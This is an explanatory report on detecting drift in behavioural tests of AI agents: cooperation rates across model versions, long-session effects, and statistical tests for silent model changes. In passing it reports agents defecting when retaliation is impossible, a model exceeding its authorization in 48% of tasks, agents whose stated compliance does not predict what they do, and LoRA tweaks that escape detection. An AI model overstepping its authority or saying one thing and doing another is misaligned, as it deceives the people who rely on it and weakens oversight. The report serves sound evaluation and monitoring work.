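# Detecting drift in behavioral measures of AI agents and deciding when to re-test

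## What can go out of date in a test of an AI agent's dispositions?

An AI agent is a computer program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or a firm by taking actions on its own, such as writing messages, placing orders or editing files. Developers and buyers test such agents before relying on them. Most of the tests measure capability, which is what an agent can do. Others measure dispositions, which are stable tendencies to behave in certain ways, such as cooperating or keeping agreements. An agent that is able to keep an agreement may still tend to break it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It calls the things a system tends to do "propensities" and provides test items for 28 of them.

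A test of an agent's dispositions is run on a particular date, but people usually rely on the result indefinitely. A firm that tested an agent in March still acts on the result in October, when the vendor may have changed the agent, new people may be scoring the test, and the agent may be serving different customers. Researchers call such changes drift. Which changes matter depends on what the firm wanted the result for.

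### A purchasing agent and a game

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to buy parts. Many of the agent's agreements with suppliers are never written into a contract. For example, it promises to order the same volume next quarter if the price holds, or to give two weeks' notice before it stops buying a part. The manufacturer wants the agent to keep these informal agreements because suppliers remember broken ones and charge more later. Waiting a year to see how many the agent keeps would be the most reliable test, but it would take too long to be useful, so the manufacturer uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a quick substitute.

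In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) gave each player 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 points and the cooperator got none. Within a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both players score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The pair plays ten rounds and sees the full history, so each player can respond to the other's earlier moves. The agent's score is its cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which it cooperates. This rate ranged from 1.5% to 71.5% across the 25 language models Affonso tested, so the score does distinguish between agents.

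The game resembles the supplier's situation, though it isn't the same, in that a player can gain now by breaking its word and lose later. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds but in none of the tenth rounds, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of tenth rounds. A single cooperation rate averages over all the rounds, but a manufacturer about to leave a supplier is in effect in the tenth.

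One game is also weak evidence about an agent, so researchers prefer a battery, a fixed set of test items or games that together measure one or more dispositions. Affonso's battery has 38 games, covering trust, fairness, bargaining and risk as well as cooperation. Romero and colleagues use multiple-choice scenarios instead of games. They treat cooperativeness (a preference for joint outcomes) and competitiveness (a preference for relative advantage) as separate dispositions, and note that an agent can be high on both. For simplicity, the purchasing agent here has one score from one game.

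### What makes the score worth having

The game score is useful to the manufacturer only if it predicts how the agent will behave in deployment. How well a test score predicts a later outcome is called its predictive validity.

There is some evidence that game scores can have predictive validity. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 language models play six economic games, then put the same models in teams that analyzed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. Behavior in the games predicted the quality of the reports even after controlling for general ability, but the direction depended on the outcome. In one game, every player's payoff depends on the least effort anyone makes, and models that put more effort into it wrote more accurate but less complete reports. A score therefore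 has predictive validity only for particular outcomes, and evidence that it predicts report quality doesn't show that it predicts how an agent handles promises to suppliers.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, likewise found that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on held-out tasks. Other tests predict behavior poorly. In *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian leanings in language models, questionnaires with fixed answers had a median correlation of 0.01 with behavior in realistic tasks. The 95% interval runs from −0.47 to 0.61, so a moderate link is possible but shouldn't be relied on, even if a questionnaire gives much the same result every time.

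Re-measurement means running the battery again to get a current score, while revalidation means checking again, against deployment outcomes, that the score predicts behavior. The manufacturer can re-measure its agent in an afternoon, but to revalidate the test it needs records of agreements kept and broken by agents with known scores, which take months to build up. The time needed differs even in the laboratory, where Kumar and colleagues needed a median of 1.5 minutes for a sweep of all six games and 10.4 minutes for a single run of the team task.

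### Score and behavior as two variables

X is an agent's test score, treated as either high or low for simplicity, and Y is whether the agent keeps an agreement in deployment. A relation between X and Y can only be observed across a population of agents, such as the many purchasing agents that a vendor's customers run with different models and instructions. P(X) is then the distribution of scores in that population, P(Y) is the distribution of behavior, and P(Y|X) is the distribution of behavior among agents with a given score. The test is informative as long as P(Y|X) differs between high and low scorers.

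The joint distribution of the two variables splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) derive three possibilities from this in *Learning under Concept Drift*: the scores change and the link stays the same, the link changes and the scores stay the same, or both change. A change in P(Y) is not a fourth possibility, because P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) does (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015, *Characterizing Concept Drift*). But P(X) and P(Y|X) can both change, or P(Y|X) alone can change, in ways that cancel out and leave average behavior the same.

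Researchers use "concept drift" in different senses. Lu and colleagues apply it to any change in the joint distribution of a predictor X and an outcome Y. For tests, a narrower sense is more useful, in which the term means a change over time in P(Y|X), the relation between the predictor and the outcome it predicts. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) calls this "real" concept drift and calls a change in P(X) "virtual" drift. Webb and colleagues add "pure covariate drift" for when only P(X) changes, and "pure class drift" for when P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not.

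In machine learning, X normally stands for a model's inputs and Y for the correct labels. Gama and colleagues give the example of a trained model that uses sensor readings from a chemical plant (X) to predict the true quality of the product (Y). Here the test is the predictor and Y is the agent's conduct, which can be confusing because the agent is also a trained model. The mathematics is the same, but much less data is available. Webb and colleagues ran their experiments on simulated streams of 300,000 cases each, whereas Affonso tested 25 models and Kumar and colleagues tested 41, and each observation of Y takes the manufacturer a season of dealings with suppliers.

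### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Any of these distributions can change at different speeds. Drift is sudden when one state replaces another almost at once. Gama and colleagues give the example of engineers replacing a worn-out sensor with one that has a different calibration. Similarly, a vendor might replace the model behind the purchasing agent overnight. After a sudden change, the old test result is out of date from a specific day, even if nobody outside the vendor knows which day.

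Gradual drift does not happen on a single day. In its most common form, the old and new states coexist for a while, and the new one takes a growing share. Webb and colleagues write this as a mixture, (1 − f) × old + f × new, where f rises from 0 to 1. If the old version of an agent keeps 90% of its agreements and the new version keeps 50%, a vendor that has moved a quarter of its customers to the new version will see 80% kept overall (0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50). Some authors use "incremental" for a different kind of drift, in which a single state passes through intermediate stages, as when a sensor slowly wears out. The manufacturer's market might change in this way as more of its suppliers use AI agents to sell.

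Recurring drift brings back an earlier state. For example, agents might keep their promises in slack months but break them every December, when parts are scarce. Revalidating the test each June would then miss the problem, because the results would be accurate only for June. An old finding that the test is valid can also become true again, so it helps to keep old results with a note of the conditions in which they were obtained.

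### What can change

Four things can change after the test: the agent, the test, the setting and the link between score and behavior.

Disposition drift is a change in the agent's own tendencies, which can happen when a vendor retrains the model or the manufacturer rewrites the agent's instructions. Zhang and Esposito (2026) followed a deployed job-interviewing agent from March to August 2026, and observe in *Reliability of AI Agents* that a vendor can update the model it serves without changing the model's name. Affonso found that dispositions do change across model generations, with cooperation falling in one company's models and rising in another's.

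Instrument drift is a change in the test's items or its judge that shifts scores even though the agent hasn't changed. A judge is an AI model that scores the agent's answers or actions. A prisoner's dilemma test doesn't need a judge, because a program can count the moves, but a test of whether an agent honored the spirit of an agreement does. A change in human reviewers can also shift scores. Two of the reviewers in Zhang and Esposito's study differed by 0.79 standard deviations when they scored the same batches of interviews, while the agent's estimated improvement over the whole period was only 0.53. When the stricter reviewer joined, the raw scores leveled off even though the agent was improving.

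The setting is everything the agent meets in deployment, such as suppliers, prices, stakes, and the length of a business relationship. A shortage of parts makes it more profitable to break promises, so an agent may start breaking more of them even if its tendencies haven't changed since March. A change of setting can also change how much of a disposition the manufacturer should want. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues model each task as having an ideal band for a propensity, and an agent does badly with too little or too much of it. A purchasing agent that never cooperates loses its suppliers, while one that always cooperates keeps honoring deals its suppliers have already broken. In a rougher market the band shifts, and a score that used to fall inside it may now fall outside.

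The link between score and behavior is the last thing that can go out of date. It often changes because one of the other three has, but it can also weaken when no individual agent has changed, because a test needs only a correlation, and a correlation can depend on the mix of agents. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medicine. Severely ill patients are more likely to get a certain treatment and less likely to recover. If the share of severe cases changes, so does the observed association between treatment and recovery, although the treatment works exactly as before. General ability could have the same effect among AI agents, and Kumar and colleagues name it as a factor that might drive both game scores and task results. Suppose more capable models cooperate more in the game and also keep better track of what they have promised.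 Once the vendor retires its weaker models, most of the association may disappear.

These four sources do not correspond neatly to the three distributions. Barboza and colleagues stress that drifts with different causes can look the same in the joint distribution of X and Y. They can therefore also look the same in the scores alone.

### Two changes, one of them invisible in the scores

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 purchasing agents each make one informal agreement. Initially, half of them score high. High scorers keep 90% of their agreements and low scorers keep 50%, so the agents keep 450 + 250 = 700 agreements, or 70%. The table compares this starting point with two later states. The last column gives the correlation between score and behavior.

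| | Agents scoring high | Kept by high scorers | Kept by low scorers | Kept overall | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.44 |
| Case A | 20% | 90% | 50% | 58% | 0.32 |
| Case B | 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 |

In case A the agents have become less cooperative. Only 200 now score high, but the link between score and behavior is intact, so they keep 180 + 400 = 580 agreements. Re-measurement is enough to correct the forecast. The vendor runs the game again, finds 20% high scorers, applies the old rates of 90% and 50%, and correctly forecasts 58%. The correlation drops from 0.44 to 0.32 even though a high score means what it did before, because a correlation also depends on how the scores are spread. Comparing the rates at each score is therefore a better way to detect concept drift than comparing correlations.

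The correct forecast in case A assumes that the test has stayed the same. The test could instead have become stricter while the agents stayed the same, so that 300 of the former high scorers now score low, though they keep agreements as often as the other former high scorers. As in case A, 20% of the agents would score high. But the agents would still keep 700 agreements, or 70%, and the low group would keep 65% of its agreements because it now includes 300 agents that keep 90% of theirs. A forecast of 58% would be 12 points too low.

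In Case B, the scores stay the same but no longer predict whether an agent will keep its promises. Half the agents still score high, but high and low scorers now both keep 70% of their promises. This could happen if a new price target tempts every agent to break promises and lowers each group's rate by 20 points, while a shared ledger of promises raises the low scorers' rate by 40 points because their problem had been forgetting. The average score and the average rate of promise-keeping are the same as before.

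If the manufacturer chose its agent for a high score, it expected one broken agreement in ten and now gets three. Testing the agent again would not reveal that the scores have lost all validity, because the agent would score high again. A monthly chart of scores for all 1,000 agents would not reveal it either, however many games went into it, because P(X), the distribution of scores, has not changed. Gama and colleagues note that real concept drift does not show in the distribution of the inputs. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) adds that detecting it typically takes labeled data, which for the purchasing agents means a record of agreements kept and broken. The firm has to compare each agent's record with its score, because the overall rate of kept agreements stays at 70%.

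## How much do AI agents' dispositions change between versions and during use?

The purchasing agent's score can go out of date even if the test doesn't change. The vendor may release a new version of the model, or the same version may behave differently once it has a long history or new instructions. Researchers have measured both kinds of change, and some are large enough to reverse a decision based on the old score, though several of the comparisons are weaker evidence than their headline figures suggest.

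### Cooperation across model generations

In Affonso's study, 25 models from seven developers played 51,906 trials of the 38 games, making 826,990 decisions. A model's cooperation rate is its average over ten of the games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three games in which players pay into a common pot. Affonso reports that across generations, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% for OpenAI's smaller models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google's models. The rates for Anthropic's four frontier (most capable) models all stayed between 69.0% and 71.5%.

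The OpenAI series starts with a Mini model and ends with a smaller Nano model, so it mixes the effects of size and generation. Each row in the table below stays within one product line.

| Product line | Cooperation rate, oldest to newest | Trials per model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini (4o, 4.1, 5) | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% | 414–439 |
| OpenAI Nano (4.1, 5) | 15.1%, 1.5% | 378–466 |
| OpenAI full-size (4.1, 5.3, 5.4) | 53.7%, 23.0%, 48.4% | 68–90 |
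| Gemini Flash (2.0, 2.5, 3) | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% | 549–616 |
| Gemini Pro (3, 3.1) | 56.2%, 35.7% | 56–61 |
| Claude Sonnet (4.5, 4.6) | 69.0%, 70.9% | 87–90 |
| Claude Opus (4.5, 4.6) | 70.4%, 71.5% | 71–72 |

Newer versions of OpenAI's small models still cooperate less when size is held fixed. A manufacturer that upgraded from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get an agent that cooperates about an eighth as often. Affonso describes this upgrade as a 33-fold change, but that figure is for the change from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano.

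Among OpenAI's full-size models, cooperation dropped by more than half between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.3, then mostly recovered in GPT-5.4 (95% interval 39.8% to 57.0%). Among Google's models, cooperation rose only in the Flash line, while the Pro line lost 20 points in a single version step. The table shows that one version step can move cooperation by 20 points or more in either direction, so the manufacturer can't assume that a newer model will cooperate more or that it will cooperate less.

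Comparing one row with another is riskier because Affonso used two designs. Sixteen models, most of them smaller, played each other, copies of themselves and a set of fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Each pairing had five trials. The other nine models, which include all the full-size OpenAI, Gemini Pro, Sonnet and Opus models, played only the fixed strategies, once each.

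The choice of opponents affects a model's cooperation rate because most models cooperate mainly with players who cooperate. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, cooperated in 39.8% of rounds and Claude Opus 4.6 in 71.5%, and Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative. But the opponents of Opus 4.6 had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, and Haiku's opponents in only 50%. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% after one defected, while Haiku's rates were 68.5% and 5.1%. If both had faced cooperation half the time, Opus 4.6 would have cooperated in about 49% of rounds and Haiku in about 37%, which would narrow the gap from about 32 percentage points to 12. This estimate is rough because a player's moves influence what its opponent does next.

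The evidence for Anthropic's stability is also limited. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 63.8% to 79.3%, so the comparison could easily have missed a real change of several points between versions, and it covers only the change from 4.5 to 4.6.

### Equal averages, different play

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 have nearly the same average cooperation rate, but in the tenth and final round, Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 32.2% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 58.9%. With about 90 trials each, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. A manufacturer that compared only the averages would have missed that the newer model is almost twice as likely to cooperate with a partner it won't play again.

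Google's Pro models show the reverse. Average cooperation fell from 56.2% to 35.7% between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but both models defected in every tenth round. GPT-4.1 also defected in nearly every tenth round, cooperating in only 1.5% of them, compared with 47.1% of ninth rounds.

Models with similar average cooperation rates can also differ in how they respond when a partner defects. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated in 38.5% of rounds and Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral, in 37.5%. After an opponent defected, GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated 5.6% of the time and Ministral 24.1%. If a supplier delivered late once, GPT-4.1 Mini would probably stop honoring its side of the deal, whereas Ministral might give the supplier another chance. Cooperation rates for the final round and for rounds after a defection can be calculated without running more games, so it makes sense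 to record them alongside the average.

### Strategies written by successive models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) also compared successive models from the same companies, and found less change. Each model wrote 75 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma (25 meant to be aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral) and turned them into computer programs. The programs then played matches of 1,000 rounds against each other.

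The payoffs from these matches went into a Moran process, a simple simulation of evolution. It starts with 12 agents, each using strategies of one attitude (aggressive, cooperative or neutral). Agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied, each copy replaces another agent, and the run ends when all 12 have the same attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar ran the process 500 times per condition and took the figures for the older models from a study by Willis and colleagues, who had designed the protocol.

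When the population started with four agents of each kind, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive strategies took over in 4% of runs and its cooperative strategies in 49%. For its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 2% and 49%. Aggressive strategies took over in 14% of runs with ChatGPT-4o and 2% with GPT-5.4 Mini, while cooperative strategies took over in 53% with both models.

Zúñiga Bolívar's conclusion that the two Claude models are indistinguishable holds only for the balanced start. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, aggressive strategies took over in 36% of runs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12% for Sonnet 4.6. For the two OpenAI models, the share fell from 66% to 22%.

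The two studies tested different models and measured different things, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the decline that Affonso found among OpenAI's small models. The aggressive strategies that GPT-5.4 Mini wrote earned only 45% as much as its cooperative ones, so cooperation may have won partly because the model was bad at writing aggressive strategies. A model could write strategies like these and still defect in every round when it plays for itself. Affonso's measure is more relevant to the purchasing agent, which acts on its own behalf in each deal.

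### Refusals, opinions and staying within scope

Dispositions other than cooperation also change between versions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early demonstration now mainly of historical interest, compared the answers of the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 to the same questions. The share of 100 sensitive questions that the model answered directly fell from 21.0% to 5.0%, and the share of 1,506 opinion survey questions that it answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%.

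GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% in the March 2023 version to 51.1% in the June version. At least part of the drop came from a weaker tendency to follow instructions, rather than a loss of ability. The prompt asked the model to reason step by step, which the March version did, but the June version simply gave an answer. The June version also called almost all of the 1,000 numbers composite, which by itself gives a score of about 50% because half of them were prime.

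GPT-3.5 answered nearly every survey question in both March and June, but 27% of its answers were different in June. Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice to check how much of this change could be noise. The answers differed between runs in 2.8% of cases for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the 27% was a real change.

In a more recent comparison, OpenAI gave two of its models a difficult or impossible task to see whether they would go beyond what they were authorized to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

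OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely overall to violate safety and security restrictions. But an overall improvement doesn't mean every disposition has improved. A new version of the purchasing agent might stay within its authority and yet negotiate less hard for some purposes than for others. The manufacturer could easily miss this, because it could blame a low success rate on a difficult market. A new version therefore needs a separate check for each disposition the buyer relies on.

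### A different model under the same instructions

Sometimes the customer changes the model. The manufacturer might move its purchasing agent to a cheaper model and keep everything else, including the agent's role description, notes on past dealings and rules. It might naturally assume that the agent will behave as before.

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in 5,760 runs with three open-weight models. In scenarios from 12 regulated fields, the agent had to choose between following a policy and giving in to pressure, for example from a manager in a hurry. The researchers asked the agent before each scenario how it would handle such a conflict, and pushed back once more after it chose. They counted a difference between two models as drift only if it was larger than the difference between two runs of the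 same model.

Some swaps changed how often the agent complied with the policy and others did not. Every model claimed beforehand that it would comply, so the claims could not be used to predict which swaps would cause trouble. Asking the new purchasing agent whether it keeps its promises would be just as uninformative, so the manufacturer has to test it in a situation where it would gain by breaking one.

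### Long sessions

An agent's behavior can also change while its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. A language model responds to everything in its context, the text it receives as input. In a long task, the context includes earlier messages, files and the results of the agent's own actions, so the model's input at the thousandth step is very different from its input in a fresh test.

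Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, studied this with 57 real work sessions, most of them in software engineering. For their main comparison, they stopped at 12 points in one session of 9,643 steps. At each point they asked an unrelated question in a copy of the conversation, then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length.

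One question was about the model's favorite programming language. A model would typically reply that it has no preferences after the filler, but after the real session it might name Python and explain why. A judge model rated the answers from 0 to 3 for how much they sounded like a standard assistant. Of the 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session. Claude Haiku 4.5's score dropped by 0.83 points, and Claude Opus 4.1's did not drop.

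Across the 57 sessions, the change was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way in, and then declined slightly. Long-running agents regularly summarize their history to save space, but this made almost no difference (an average change of −0.03 points over 169 such events). Text from an unrelated session had a similar effect to the real history, so it seems that any real working material is enough to cause the shift. A test that starts from an empty conversation may therefore misrepresent an agent that has been working for even a short time.

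The size of the effect is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues repeated the measurement on all 57 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, their main judge found an average drop of 0.165 points. Judges from five model families disagreed even about the direction of the change, and their pooled estimate was about 1% of the scale. However, they agreed on which models shifted more than others. The researchers also ran a test that needs no judge, asking for a single computer command with no introduction. After the real session, the four Anthropic models in the main comparison broke this rule more often, and several models from other companies gave much longer answers.

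In the main comparison, every model read a transcript that Claude had produced, so some of the shift may be imitation of Claude's style. The questions also concern tone and stated preferences, such as a favorite programming language. Naming a favorite language doesn't make an agent more or less likely to keep a promise, so the manufacturer can't use this study to determine whether long sessions affect cooperation.

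### Longer memory of past play

More direct evidence on cooperation comes from experiments that vary how much of the past an agent can see. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, against copies of themselves. After each round there was a 99% chance of another, which the players knew, up to a limit of 500 rounds. The researchers varied how many past rounds the players could see, from 0 to 80, and ran each setting three times.

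In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the model could see more past rounds. In the other ten it stayed at 95% or more. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, had the steepest fall in the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperated in 92.1% of rounds when it could see two past rounds, 36.2% when it could see five and 20.6% when it could see 80. Five of the seven models almost always cooperated in this game at every history length from one round upward. But one of those five, Gemma-3-12B, became less cooperative in the trust game, falling from 51.2% with two visible rounds to 9.5% with 80.

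Cooperation fell mainly because of what the history contained, rather than because models handle long prompts badly. When Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tried. A single defection stays in the history for many rounds, and each act of retaliation adds another defection.

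Reasoning often made this worse. In the game where the effect was strongest for Llama-3.3-70B, the model cooperated in every round when it gave only its decision and in 6.9% of rounds when it first reasoned in writing. The researchers suggest that when the model reasons in writing, it discusses past defections at greater length and can justify retaliation more easily.

Because the models played copies of themselves, two players that remembered past defections could have lowered each other's cooperation. But when the researchers paired a player that saw 80 rounds with one that saw two, the player with the longer memory cooperated less, by 28 points with Llama-4-Scout. Most models in this study are small and well behind the current frontier, so the size of the effect may be different for a purchasing agent built on a stronger model.

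The risk is still easy to check for. A test like Affonso's starts with an empty record and ends after ten rounds, while a purchasing agent may have a year of dealings with a supplier on file, including every late delivery. The manufacturer could run the game again with a realistic record and compare the two scores. If they differ, it should use the one that matches the agent's working conditions.

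### Changed instructions

Most agents also have a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each task. Affonso used no system prompt, and planned to vary the players' stated goals and personality but did not do so at scale. The cooperation rates therefore describe models without the kind of instructions a deployed agent normally has.

The wording of a request can matter more than the version of the model. Zúñiga Bolívar asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for strategies directly, then separately had it criticize and rewrite its first attempts. When aggressive agents started as the majority, they took over in 12% of runs with the original strategies and 59% with the rewritten ones. Switching from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.6 changed the same figure by 24 points. These were requests for strategies, not system prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

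Kang and colleagues ran three models with and without standing text that described a rule-abiding assistant and included a few memories of resisting pressure. The text made one model much more compliant and had a negligible effect on the other two. The manufacturer therefore can't assume that a sentence telling its agent to honor informal agreements will work, or that it will keep working after a change of model.

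### Announced changes, silent changes and what has stayed stable

Vendors usually announce a new version under a new name, and some publish test results for it. The announcement gives the manufacturer a date for re-measurement but little basis for predicting how behavior will change. Affonso found that neither capability gains nor announced changes in training predicted whether cooperation would rise or fall. Vendors can also change the model behind an existing name without telling customers, who can then detect the change only by monitoring the model's behavior.

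Other changes come from the firm that uses the agent. If the manufacturer rewrites the instructions or lets the agent keep a longer record, it knows the date of the change but may not think of the result as a different agent. The agent's history also grows during use, so when it negotiates in October it has read more than it had in March. This change has no specific date because nobody decides on it.

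Some dispositions have varied little. Across the 25 models in Affonso's study, which span several generations, the success rate in games that reward matching choices stayed between 0.62 and 0.85, and an index of competitiveness stayed between 0.28 and 0.38. Twenty of the models scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking that runs from 0 to 1. Similarity between models is only indirect evidence of stability over time, but it means a new version is less likely to surprise users on these measures than on cooperation or trust. During long sessions in the study by Ding and colleagues, models' answers to plain questions about what they are, such as whether they are a person, shifted by an average of 0.09 points, compared with 0.63 for questions about their relationship with the user.

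## How can a user tell that the model behind an unchanged name has changed?

The purchasing agent reaches its model through an endpoint, an internet address where a provider runs the model for customers. The manufacturer chooses the model by name, but the name doesn't determine exactly what runs there. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o noticeably more agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) that the model kept the name GPT-4o throughout, so users could not tell which version they had.

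Dated names such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 are supposed to be more stable than undated ones. To check this, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt 69,600 times to six OpenAI model names, some dated and some not, between March and May 2026. With each answer, OpenAI returned a code for the system configuration that had produced it. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code came with more than 18.8% of a name's answers. New hardware or software can change the code even if the model is the same, so these figures don't show that the models changed that often. But a code that varies this much is useless for detecting model changes, and OpenAI now lists it as deprecated, so users have to look at the model's answers instead.

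### Comparing two samples of answers

A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same prompt differently twice in a minute. One answer from June and one from October therefore reveal very little. The user needs many answers from each date to compare the distributions they came from. If P is the distribution of answers to a fixed set of prompts in June and Q is the distribution in October, the null hypothesis is that P = Q. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the problem in this form. A permutation test can then check the hypothesis:

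1. Collect N answers on each date, using the same prompts and settings.
2. Calculate a statistic that measures how far apart the two samples are.
3. Pool all 2N answers and split them at random into two groups of N, ignoring the dates.
4. Calculate the same statistic for the two random groups.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 1,000. The p-value is the share of random splits whose statistic is at least as large as the real one.

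If nothing has changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, and splitting the answers by date should give a gap like that of a random split. Suppose four answers from June have 10, 11, 12 and 13 words, and four from October have 15, 16, 17 and 18. The averages differ by 5 words. There are 70 ways to divide the eight answers into a June group and an October group of four each, and only two of them (the real split and the same split with the dates swapped) give a gap that large. The p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

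The test makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions, but it assumes that the answers are independent. If all the June requests happened to reach one server and all the October requests another, the test could reject the null hypothesis even though the provider had run both servers all along.

### Whole texts and simple features

Methods differ mainly in the statistic they use in step 2. Gao and colleagues measure the similarity of two texts by counting the positions where their tokens match. They calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the average similarity among the June texts, plus the average among the October texts, minus twice the average similarity between a June text and an October text. If P = Q, the three averages are the same apart from noise, so the result is close to zero.

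With about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, this test detected a typical alteration about three times in four (its median power was 77.4%). The alterations included watermarking and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

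The test's power varied widely between models. When the researchers stored the weights as 8-bit numbers, the test always detected the change in Llama-3.1 70B but detected it only 8% of the time in the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also reports power close to 5% for a smaller quantized model.

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare samples of text on simpler features, such as word count or how positive the text sounds. For word count, the test calculates the share of texts in each sample that are no longer than a given length. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any length. A user who tests many features must set a stricter threshold for each, because every extra test is another chance of a false alarm.

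The main drawback is that the method needs many texts. With 11,000 texts per sample, word count almost always revealed a 3-point difference in the share written by a second model, but never a 2-point difference. These results come from old OpenAI models, most of which have been retired. An advantage is that the user learns something concrete, such as that answers have become longer.

### Log-probability tracking

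Both methods use only the tokens the model generated. Some endpoints also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the model's probabilities, for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These provide much more information per request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) showed that the prompt "x" and one output token are enough to detect very small changes.

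Log probabilities fluctuate even when the model is the same, partly because providers process requests in batches of varying size and on different machines. Chauvin and colleagues therefore send the prompt N times on each date and average the results for each token. If a token is missing from one of the answers, they fill in the lowest log probability in that answer. Their statistic is the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

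S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ(1) − āᵢ(2)|

Here n is the number of different tokens observed, and āᵢ(1) and āᵢ(2) are the average log probabilities of token i on the first and second dates. If one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.70 and another's from −1.20 to −1.10, S is (0.20 + 0.10)/2 = 0.15. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

A one-letter prompt is enough to detect a change because most modifications, such as fine-tuning (further training on new examples), alter nearly all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts its response to almost any prompt. Longer prompts of up to 33 tokens improved detection by only about one percentage point.

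Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare detection methods. They took five small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and made 58 altered versions of each. They made some versions by fine-tuning the model for 1 to 512 steps, and others by adding random noise to its weights or removing some of them. They then compared each original model with itself 1,000 times and with each altered version 1,000 times. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a comparison with an altered model gives a larger statistic than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

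| Method | Prompts | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x" | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on a standard algebra test | 100 questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 texts to continue | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs are for sending each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1 prices. Each comparison used 10 answers per prompt from each model, so collecting a new sample at this rate takes ten hours.

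The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the overall scores don't establish that log-probability tracking is more accurate than the algebra test. The clearest advantage of log-probability tracking is that it costs less than a thousandth as much as either alternative. It also detected smaller changes, reaching an AUC of 0.9 when about 0.1% of a model's weights were missing, while the algebra test needed about 6% missing and model equality testing needed half. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the model, so a vendor could make a light adjustment of this kind without being detected.

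A bigger limitation is that many endpoints don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Providers can also make the method more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter.

### Four months of hourly checks

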